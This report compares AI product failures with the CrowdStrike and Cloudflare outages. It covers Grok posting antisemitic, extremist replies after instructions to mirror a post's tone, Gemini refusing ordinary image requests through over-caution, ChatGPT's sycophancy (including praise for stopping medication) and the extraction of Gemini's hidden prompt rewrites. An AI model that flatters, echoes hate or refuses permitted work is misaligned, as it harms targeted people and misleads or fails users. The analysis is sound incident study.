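The second line, which told the bot to reflect the tone of the post, did damage because it was in the operator's instructions. Those instructions outrank the user's, so a stranger usually cannot talk a chatbot out of its rules. But this line let the author of a post set the tone of the reply. If the post was a rant about Jews, the reply that followed the instruction most faithfully was another rant about Jews. xAI found that the bot prioritized matching earlier posts in the thread over refusing or answering responsibly.

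The third line probably made matters worse. Grok had to be engaging without repeating the post, so it had to add something, and the easiest thing to add to an extremist post is a more extreme statement. Each reply then became part of the thread. xAI said the instructions reinforced leanings that users had already triggered in the same thread, so one hostile post could influence a whole series of answers.

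### The dispute over the cause

xAI's explanation puts the fault entirely outside the model. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". In August its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told a group of House members that the incident had involved no changes to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and called it "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter.

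Before 12 July, many observers blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims. This was reasonable, because xAI had added the line days before the outburst and removed it right afterwards. On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that this line and the one about media bias had caused the problem. He later added a note that xAI had blamed different instructions.

The published line fits the evidence less well than the retired ones. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, collected complaints about the new published prompt. Users objected to an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Times later reproduced this kind of partisan shift with the published prompts, but it is much less extreme than recommending camps. The timing of the first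 antisemitic replies is also important. The lawmakers' letter mentions several antisemitic threads in the days after 4 July but does not date them individually. Any from before 11 pm on 7 July would need another explanation, and they are hard to check now that X has deleted posts.

The retired and existing instructions may both have contributed to the bot's behaviour on 8 July. xAI added the retired instructions to the existing ones, so the prompt that day probably combined permission to be politically incorrect with instructions not to fear giving offence and to match the tone of the post. xAI blamed only retired instructions, but it published no figures from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how the bot would have behaved with the retired instructions alone.

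A more serious objection is that no prompt should be able to do this. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, since nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism with a small edit. Even if the edit did unlock the behaviour, Bicking argued, that would suggest xAI was less strict about safety. ChatGPT offers some support for this, because its April 2025 prompt also included an instruction to match the user's tone but produced nothing like MechaHitler. However, ChatGPT was answering in private conversations, while Grok was reading threads on X.

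Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher formerly of Twitter, made a similar case in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* He thought a change in training was more likely to be the cause than a line in the prompt. He said a careful company would train a model not to produce hate speech, or at least run a second model to detect it. Relying on one line of the prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Messing spoke before xAI gave its full explanation and had only the published line to judge, so his doubts about the trigger carry less weight than his point about missing defences. xAI partly confirmed that point on the evening of 8 July, when it announced that it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that any earlier filter of that kind had failed.

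Musk gave the critics their best evidence. On 12 July, the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. He was blaming the general model underneath the chatbot, which his company had just said was not at fault.

The two statements are compatible if one explains what triggered the replies and the other explains why the trigger worked. xAI may well be right that the weights did not change on 7 July. But those weights produced all of the replies, and a model trained more strongly against hatred might not have followed an instruction to match a bigot's tone. So Lim's claim that the model "remained unaffected throughout" is true only in the sense that nobody had altered it.

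*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this weakness on ordinary days. The researchers collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving the reply bot between March and October 2025. An automated classifier flagged 366 of the bot's replies (0.09%) as toxic. When the researchers read these replies, they found that a user had usually asked the bot to play a character, or had sworn at it and got swearing back. Most of the toxic language was crude rather than hateful. The low rate is weak evidence about 8 July because the collection lacks deleted posts. The classifier found no identity attacks, even though the period includes the MechaHitler replies.

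Tone-matching does not explain everything either. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. In a TechCrunch report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok "easily falsified". Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" is therefore the weakest, and it also shifts some of the blame to users. xAI's longer account holds up better, because an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence can affect a reply even to a polite post.

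Most likely, the retired instructions triggered the outburst in a model that was unusually easy to steer toward such output. The published line may have contributed.

### What the published edits can settle

After the May incident, outsiders could follow xAI's edits to Grok's instructions on GitHub. Neumann and colleagues list several edits from a single week in July, and news reports cover the one in May.

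| Date (July 2025) | Change to the published prompts |
|---|---|
| 6 or 7 July | xAI adds the lines on media bias and on politically incorrect claims |
| 9 July | It deletes the line on politically incorrect claims |
| 12 July | It adds "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| 15 July | It adds "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and deletes a line that included "You never parrot the crap from context" |

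The date of the change is uncertain because Quiroz-Gutierrez's source put it on Monday 7 July and others put it on the weekend. The deletion seems to have happened on the night of 8 July, US time, because The Week's *Musk chatbot Grok praises Hitler on X* already mentioned it on the 9th.

Three days after deleting the line, on the day of its apology, xAI restored the same permission in slightly different words. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) noted that Grok 4's prompt had included the permission from the start, just after xAI had removed it for Grok 3. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it still there after the edit of 15 July. So xAI probably removed the line as a precaution while it looked for the cause, not as an admission that the line was at fault, and then decided that the line was safe or worth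 the risk. These edits reflect xAI's judgment of the line, and are weaker evidence of its effect than a test would be.

The published prompts cannot show which instructions the bot was using on 8 July. Willison searched their history for the line about not being afraid to offend people and did not find it. The omission may be innocent, since xAI began publishing prompts in May and instructions it retired before then would never have appeared. Still, the public record lacks the text that xAI blames, and xAI is the only source for it. Willison also pointed out that xAI updated the repository by hand, so an entry's date is when someone posted the text, which may not be when the bot started using it.

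The repository also covers several products, so it is easy to misread. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis, xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July, but Neumann and colleagues date its return to 12 July. The two accounts may be describing different files.

Comparing answers avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on the company publishing the right text. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's published prompt, and a copy that the researchers rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview, to test a method for detecting ideological bias. The results suggested that the method works on long, real prompts as well as short, artificial ones, though the test used only one pair of prompts. Such a method could detect a shift in a bot's behaviour even if the published prompt had not changed, but it could not identify the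 line responsible.

### Why the promises of May did not prevent July

Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July behaviour to "unauthorized changes", but xAI used "unauthorized" for the May change and called the July one an "unintended update". The main control xAI promised in May was against employees editing the prompt without permission, which by xAI's account nobody did in July. Someone updated code, presumably with permission, and the code pulled in old text. A reviewer checking that update might never have seen the eleven instructions. Deleting retired instructions so that software could no longer reach them would have been a better protection.

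Publishing the prompts did not help either. In February, users had found the offending line by reading Grok's instructions. In July, they blamed a suspicious line in the published prompt, but the text that xAI holds responsible was somewhere else. xAI had invited the public to comment on every prompt change, but nobody at the company knew about the July change when it happened.

The monitoring worked better, if the monitoring team existed by then. xAI says that it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. It kept the bot running for more than three hours after that, even if "morning" means just before noon. It could have prevented many of the replies by switching the bot off sooner. On 21 July, the lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May. In a letter answering a different group of lawmakers, Lim described "extensive evaluations"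 before updates and listed new steps taken since July.

xAI's statement describes those evaluations in more detail. Before connecting a new model to the bot, the company tests the model by itself, and then tests the whole bot, including its system prompt, with simulated users who resemble the people on X. This is more than most operators have disclosed about testing a prompt. But the detailed description is about new models, and the statement leaves open whether the code update of 7 July went through the same tests. If it did, they missed a fault that users found within hours. It seems more likely that xAI did not treat the update as a change to the bot's behaviour. Afterwards it reran the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies to check that its fix worked, and added new checks before release. Running hostile threads through the bot after any change to the code around it, even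 one that seems unrelated, would have had a good chance of catching this fault.

### Who saw the replies

According to xAI, the fault affected only the Grok bot on X, so people who used Grok's own app, or products that other companies had built on the API, should have noticed nothing. The retired instructions applied to every reply the bot wrote during those 16 hours, but many users who asked about football or the weather probably got a normal answer.

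In another way, the fault reached further than ChatGPT's did. HH flattered people in private conversations, but Grok's replies were posts that anyone reading the thread could see, including people who had never used Grok. Some posts were about particular people, such as the man whose assault Grok described, and those people could be harmed even if they had never typed "@grok". Nobody has published a count of how many people saw the posts. In the sample that Migliarini and colleagues collected, the bot's replies got 39 likes each on average, so an ordinary reply has an audience well beyond the person who asked. Users often ask the bot to settle political arguments, so many of its readers are already in a dispute and may take its answer as a ruling.

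The public replies later affected a different product, Grok 4. On 15 July xAI explained why Grok 4 had been answering "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the previous week's replies. Willison reported that xAI edited the prompt again, this time telling Grok 4 not to rely on what other people had written about it.

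## Gemini's faulty images of people and their suspension in 2024

On 22 February 2024, more than a year before the faults in ChatGPT and Grok, Google switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people. The three-week-old feature had drawn founding fathers of the United States as Black and Asian men, shown Asian women in Nazi uniform, and refused to draw a white couple.

### How a request became a picture

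Google launched the feature on 1 February, when the chatbot was still called Bard. Google's launch post, *Bard’s latest updates*, describes it as free and available in English in most countries. The Decoder reported that Google had excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland and limited the feature to adults.

The chatbot passed each request for a picture to a separate model, Imagen 2. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* describes it as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture matches a text description. Imagen 2 works from whatever text it receives, so changing the text before it reaches the model also changes the picture.

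The day after the suspension, a senior vice president at Google published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature to avoid known failures of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people when a request did not specify who to show, as with football players or someone walking a dog.

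Google had a real problem to correct, because image models learn from pictures collected online, mostly from the United States and Europe, and tend to repeat the stereotypes in them. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" and got twenty pictures of people who all appeared to be young white men.

### The evidence that Google rewrote requests

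Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of, and his post does not mention rewriting users' requests. Outsiders mostly concluded that Google was adding words to requests before they reached Imagen 2. This was a known technique that OpenAI had used since July 2022. Baum and Villasenor saw DALL-E 3 turn "a group of rich people" into a paragraph that began with "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people".

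The earliest evidence for Gemini is from about two weeks before the suspension, when Peter Gostev, an AI expert, published a prompt that made the chatbot reveal the text it submitted when making images. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, he found that Google's modified requests explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) more cautiously says that Gemini "seems" to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary", and cites an X user who got the chatbot to describe the process. As with Grok's remark about its filters, a chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence.

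Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms in The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). The system might add words to a user's prompt without showing them, perhaps chosen at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might re-rank its results by making ten pictures, sorting them by skin tone and showing the four with the darkest skin. If three of the ten showed darker-skinned people, their share would rise from 30% of the pictures made to 75% of those shown.

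But re-ranking can only promote pictures the model has already made. The best-known post on X appeared to show four results for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America". All four men were non-white, and one wore a traditional Native American headdress. An image model is unlikely to draw four such men in ten attempts from that prompt alone, so words added to the prompt explain the result better.

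The most detailed account is from unnamed people close to the project, and Google has not confirmed it. According to Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, the process had these steps:

1. Gemini recognised that the user wanted a picture and sent the request to a smaller language model, whose only job was to rewrite it.
2. The smaller model produced several versions. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and so on. It had learned to do this from examples written by another language model, which followed several pages of Google's instructions on diversity.
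3. The image model checked the rewritten requests against safety rules, made the pictures, checked those too, and returned them.

Solana's article is fiercely hostile to Google's diversity policies, but its technical description is specific and fits what Gostev saw. It would also fit Raghavan's word "tuned", since Google would have trained the rewriting model. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* confirms that Google uses the general technique, telling developers that some later versions of Imagen rewrite requests by default. It describes this as a way to add detail and does not mention diversity. Google very probably did rewrite requests in Gemini, but the only evidence for the arrangement of several models comes from Solana's sources.

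### The two faults Google named

The first fault, in Raghavan's words, was that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". OpenAI's 2022 rule helps show how this could happen. It applied when a request described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". "Founding father" does not mention race either, so a rule that looks only at the wording will treat the two requests alike, even though the founding fathers' race is a matter of historical record.

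Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that in the site's own tests before the suspension, requests for "America's founding fathers" and "Popes throughout the ages" both produced people of colour in the roles. Other users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and got Black men and Asian women. Some of the examples that critics posted were less wrong than others. The Washington Post noted that several cardinals then seen as possible popes were Black, and that archaeologists have evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

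The second fault, Raghavan wrote, was that "over time" the model became far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Engadget reported that the prompt "Generate a glamour shot of a [ethnicity or nationality] couple" worked for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not for white ones. Gemini also refused to produce anything when Engadget asked it to make its popes historically accurate.

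Raghavan's explanation does not fully account for this, because general over-caution about ethnicity should have blocked the other couples as well. The system may have learned to associate requests for "white" people with racist material, but Google has not said so.

It is unclear how often either fault occurred. Before the suspension, a Washington Post reporter got Gemini to produce images of white people by asking for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a gay couple, among others. The claim that Gemini could not draw white people at all was therefore too strong.

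Google tested the feature before launch. Bloomberg's sources, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024), said it had passed several internal reviews, but that Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results. Google had also red-teamed Imagen 2 for harmful content. A historically implausible portrait of a pope may well pass a check for violent or sexual images, and if the rewriting happened outside Imagen 2, tests of that model alone would have missed it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed "not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*. More seriously, Solana's sources alleged that the team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before launch.

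### From launch to a partial return

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | Google adds image generation to Bard |
| 8 February | Google renames Bard Gemini |
| 21 February | Complaints spread widely on X; Google says the feature is "missing the mark" |
| 22 February | Google suspends images of people |
| 23 February | Raghavan publishes his explanation |
| 28 August | Google announces the return of images of people for paying users |
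| Early 2025 | Images of people start to work for some free users |

The complaints began before 21 February. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reports that users began noticing problems soon after launch. The complaints drew more attention in the third week, partly because Elon Musk shared the posts and called Gemini racist. Google then acted within about a day.

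On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said Gemini would be able to generate images of people again in the next few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The feature took six months to return. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, it came back with a new model, Imagen 3, in an early-access version only for subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans, starting in English. It would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and carried out red-teaming exercises.

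Free users could also use Imagen 3, but not to generate images of people. In October 2024 that still required a subscription, which cost $19.99 a month after a free trial, as PetaPixel reported in *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). The restriction began to lift in early 2025, about a year after free users lost the feature in February 2024. Li found in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some free accounts could make such images and others could not.

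### The suspension as the change that reached everyone

This case only partly fits the pattern of ChatGPT and Grok. A single decision gave a great many people the feature on one day, and the first fault seems to have been there almost from the start. But the launch added a new feature rather than worsening a product people already relied on. Anyone who never asked for a picture could use Gemini as before, and people in the excluded countries never had the feature.

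The second fault is harder to date because "over time" is ambiguous. If Google's adjustments made the model too cautious during development, the feature launched with the fault. If the model grew more cautious after 1 February, Google must have changed something in those three weeks, such as a filter or a set of instructions, because a model's weights do not change by themselves. Any such change would be a silent update, meaning a change in behaviour that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Raghavan gave no dates, so it is unclear which happened. In either case, no single identifiable update broke Gemini.

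The suspension was different because a single decision by Google stopped everyone who could generate images of people from doing so, including users who only wanted a picture of a dog walker. The block took effect quickly. The Washington Post's reporter could still make such pictures until Google blocked them on Thursday morning, and Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reports that the block was in place when the magazine tested the service that same morning. The block may at first have been wider than Google announced, because Popular Science could not get images of any kind. OpenAI later restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but Google had no earlier version with image generation to restore, because the chatbot could not make pictures before 1 February.

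### Political bias or a badly made rule

Many conservatives took the images as proof that Google had built its politics into the product. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, report that several former employees blamed a corporate culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion above excellence. One of Solana's sources said the team spent "probably half" of its engineering hours on adding diversity. By this account, the images were a predictable result of the developers' priorities, even if nobody had told the feature to depict Nazis as Black.

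Other observers saw an engineering error. Albergotti (2024) argued in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that Google had made technical mistakes in its models' guardrails while trying to reduce bias, and that nobody there had intended to depict the Pope as a woman. Dave Willner, formerly head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources and time to do it. If Solana's source is right about the engineering hours, the problem was not caused by a lack of effort.

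The historical errors favour the engineering explanation. Images of racially diverse Nazis serve no political programme, and they offended people on the left too, some of whom objected that such pictures erase the history of discrimination. Other companies made similar mistakes. Baum and Villasenor mention criticism of Meta's image generator for showing racially diverse founding fathers. Their tests of DALL-E 3 show how crude such rules can be, since the prompt "a group of rich people" triggered an instruction to show diversity but "rich people" did not.

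The refusals are better evidence of bias, at least in the result, because Gemini refused requests for images of white people but not of the other groups that Engadget tried. Critics could also point to Gemini's written answers, such as one that equated Musk's influence with Hitler's, because a rule for rewriting image requests cannot explain them. Brin said that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases", but that this was not intentional. He also said that other companies' models would give strange answers if tested deeply.

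Google said it had not intended Gemini's faults but largely admitted them. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group or to make inaccurate historical images. Hassabis called the range of people a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, went further in a staff memo that Albergotti published, writing that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable".

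The two explanations are largely compatible. Google made a judgement about values when it chose the direction of its correction, then made an engineering mistake by applying it without enough regard to context. The public evidence does not show that anyone at Google wanted the false pictures or the refusals. If managers ignored specific warnings, the failure was also one of judgement, but that allegation still rests on Solana's unnamed sources.

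Republican politicians pursued the question of intent. In a release distributed by Publicnow (2024) on 2 March, the House Judiciary Committee asked for Google's documents on the feature and for interviews with two of its managers. Vice President JD Vance was still citing a Black George Washington in 2025, The New York Sun reported in *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*. Google's internal response was mostly about process. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees in April 2024 that the company was standardising launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red-teaming and in broader evaluations of whether answers were accurate.

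## How these cases compare with the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, five months after Google suspended Gemini's images of people, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems stopped working properly. The outage resembles the AI cases in that a company changed something for all its customers at once, though no AI model caused it. CrowdStrike has also explained its mistake in much more detail than OpenAI, xAI or Google explained theirs, including the invalid memory address.

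### How an extra field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, is a program that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. CrowdStrike releases new versions only occasionally. In between, it sends out small data files that describe attackers' latest methods, so each file is a configuration push. Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive, stresses in his written statement to Congress, *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, that the company does this for speed, because attackers keep changing their methods.

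Each file contains patterns that Falcon compares with what is happening on the computer. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. Then this happened:

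1. CrowdStrike released a file with two new patterns. One of them specified, for the first time, what the 21st value had to look like.
2. Computers that were online downloaded the file.
3. The next time Windows notified Falcon of activity on one of those channels, Falcon went to its list of values to fetch the 21st.
4. The list ended at 20. Falcon took the data that came next in memory, treated it as the address of a piece of text, and tried to read from that address, which was not valid.
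5. Windows shut down with a blue error screen.

Programmers call the fourth step an out-of-bounds read. In an ordinary program, this error would usually crash only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike argues that a security program needs this access to see everything on the machine and to stop attackers from disabling the program. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

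CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, and replaced it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the fault could only reach Windows computers that had a recent version of Falcon and were online during that window.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the 8.5 million affected computers at less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage did so much damage because many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found failures in nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. More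 than half of those services were non-clinical or impossible to categorise, so the count is a poor measure of how many patients were harmed.

### Why the checks missed the mismatch

Most of CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything. If a field contains a wildcard, Falcon doesn't need to read the value. The 12 automated test cases that CrowdStrike ran on the new type of pattern all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test on 5 March used a pattern that matched any possible value. The first four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, didn't use the 21st field either. They worked, and CrowdStrike later gave their success as one reason it had trusted the July file, but their success was evidence only about the first 20 fields.

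The last check before release was a program called the Content Validator, which checked the July file against the 21-field definition and passed it. Nobody had to load the file into Falcon first, though doing that on a single Windows computer would very probably have exposed the fault. Microsoft certifies each new version of Falcon, but the certification tests use the data files current at the time, so they couldn't cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

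CrowdStrike released new program versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the data files went out 10 to 12 times a day "to all customers in one session", Meyers testified under oath at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing (*An Outage Strikes*, 2025). He said CrowdStrike had not treated the files as code because they contained only configuration. The technical distinction is real, but it was a poor guide to risk, because a data file can crash a program just as new code can.

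Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released its data files in stages too, and customers can delay them, though a computer goes without the latest protection while it waits. Still, CrowdStrike could have learned to stage these releases from a competitor. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and had then begun to release updates incrementally.

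### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Sixteen months after the CrowdStrike outage, a similar fault occurred in the data for a machine-learning system at Cloudflare. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and passing on legitimate traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request on whether it comes from a person or an automated program. A feature file lists the traits the model should consider. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

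Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the outage, 18 November:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the access permissions in a database |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Websites begin to return errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two important services to an older version of the traffic software, which reduces the damage |
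| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Cloudflare stops producing and distributing new feature files |
| 14:30 | An older, correct file reaches the network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare's text puts the first failures at 11:20, but its timeline puts them at 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30.

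The permission change was unrelated to bots, but it gave the query that built the feature file access to a second set of database tables. The query then began to list traits more than once. Cloudflare was using about 60 traits, and its software had room for 200. The duplicates took the file over the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

Cloudflare was making the permission change in stages, one part of the database at a time. This didn't help, because any updated part could produce a bad file, and each file then went to the whole network. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the network sometimes received a good file and recovered, then received a bad one five minutes later and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to go down as well.

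Customers still using Cloudflare's older traffic software saw no errors from the same file, but every visitor to their websites got a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, while those that ignored it were unaffected. The error pages from the newer software alerted Cloudflare to the problem. If all customers had been on the older software, Cloudflare might well have taken longer to notice.

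In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, Cloudflare admits to the same gap that CrowdStrike had. It released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but a configuration change could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. Before Cloudflare could close the gap, another unstaged change caused a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly found weakness in a popular web framework. The plan gives the length of the November outage as about two hours and ten minutes, but by Cloudflare's timeline most traffic took about three hours to recover.

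By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. The company expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

### The five cases side by side

The table counts the time to first remedy from the start of the fault, or from launch in Gemini's case.

| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | GPT-4o | Grok (July) | Gemini |
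|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company changed | A data file for a security program | Database permissions, which altered a bot detector's data file | The model's weights | Code that added retired instructions to the prompt | A new image feature, tuned to show a range of people |
| Trial before full release | Automated validation, but no trial on customers' computers | None for the data file | Evaluations, expert testers and an A/B test | None disclosed for this update | Internal reviews |
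| Time to full reach | Under 78 minutes, for computers that were online | Seconds for each file | About a day | Not published, probably minutes | Not published |
| How the fault showed | Blue error screens | Error pages, or false bot scores | Flattering answers | Extremist public posts | Inaccurate pictures and refusals |
| Time to first remedy | 78 minutes | About an hour and a half | More than three days | About 16 hours | Three weeks |
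| What repair required | Work on each crashed computer | An older file and restarts, all done centrally | A new prompt, then the earlier model | Switching the bot off and removing the instructions | Switching off images of people, then a new model six months later |

### Obvious failures and plausible ones

Both infrastructure companies applied a first remedy within two hours, and none of the AI companies did so in less than 16. Five cases can't establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. For example, xAI's update went live late in the evening, and Google acted within about a day once complaints about Gemini had spread. But there is good reason to expect the difference, because computers can detect a crash by themselves. Cloudflare's automated test took a few minutes at most to do so. When a chatbot flatters someone, the answer still arrives on time, so the operator's systems count it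 as a success, as they would a candid one. To find the fault, someone has to read the answers, or a program has to measure the right trait.

OpenAI concedes that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone. So some faults will reach users before the company knows about them. That is reasonable for small oddities of style, but the same kind of change in tone also led ChatGPT to praise a person for stopping their medication.

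Users aren't always good at detecting chatbot faults either, because some of them like the faulty behavior. People in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering model, whereas nobody wanted the blue screens that CrowdStrike caused. Engadget reports that some Grok users complained about the fix for its Nazi replies and called for the return of "MechaHitler". With Gemini, people disagreed about which pictures were wrong. An operator that relies on complaints and approval ratings will therefore get a more mixed signal from a chatbot fault than from a crash.

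Still, a company can notice a failure immediately without knowing its cause. Cloudflare's engineers needed about two hours after the first alarm to be confident that the feature file was the trigger, and in the meantime they tried measures aimed at other causes.

A company can also be more certain that a crash won't recur than that a model won't give bad answers again. CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, added checks that compare it with the number of fields, and said that this particular scenario was "incapable of recurring". Raghavan wrote that he could not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or inaccurate results. Google wasn't necessarily less careful. Software can check whether a list has 21 values, but a model gives bad answers to some requests and not to others, so testing can only show that bad answers have become rarer.

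### Skipped trials and a misread one

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent their files to everyone without a trial release, while OpenAI ran a trial but misread the results. Many people concluded from the CrowdStrike outage that companies should release updates in stages. Representative Mark Green told the hearing that he thought staging would have prevented the outage. He was very probably right, because the file crashed computers so reliably that even a small first group would have revealed the fault. More staging would have helped much less with GPT-4o, because the faulty model scored better on OpenAI's measurements of user approval.

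Cloudflare's older software shows that this problem isn't limited to chatbots. If Cloudflare had released the feature file in stages and watched only for error pages, it would have seen none from customers on the older software, and the release could have continued while their websites turned away real visitors. Cloudflare requires each team to define how to measure success and failure for its own service, so a staged release catches a false score only if the team thought to measure it. OpenAI was in the same position with sycophancy.

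Grok's July fault is the AI case most like CrowdStrike's. In both, a routine update activated a part of the system that had been harmless for some time. At CrowdStrike this was a field that no pattern used, and at xAI it was a block of retired instructions. Checking the new part alone would not have revealed either fault, because the new part did damage only in combination with the old one. The practical answer is to test the whole system as customers will receive it, which CrowdStrike's procedures did not require for a new data file.

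The companies' promises afterwards reflect these differences. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare promised staged releases, while Google and OpenAI mainly promised better tests, such as the "robust evals and red-teaming" in a Google staff memo that Michigan Public (2024) quoted. Staging limits how many people get a faulty version while the company watches for problems, but it doesn't help the company recognise the fault, which OpenAI and Google had failed to do before release.

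### Repair on each computer and repair from the centre

CrowdStrike withdrew its file faster than any of the other four companies applied a first remedy, but its customers faced the hardest repairs. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. A crashed computer had to stay on long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed again first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised restarting the machine on a wired connection, which would get it online faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and an encrypted disk might need a recovery key. For a virtual server, the instructions were to detach its disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file there and move the disk back.

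This was slow where technicians were scarce. Representative Mike Ezell said at the hearing that in rural Mississippi it could take days to get the right person to the computer. On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced automated methods, which Meyers credited with most of the recovery. More than 97% of Windows sensors (installed copies of Falcon) were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

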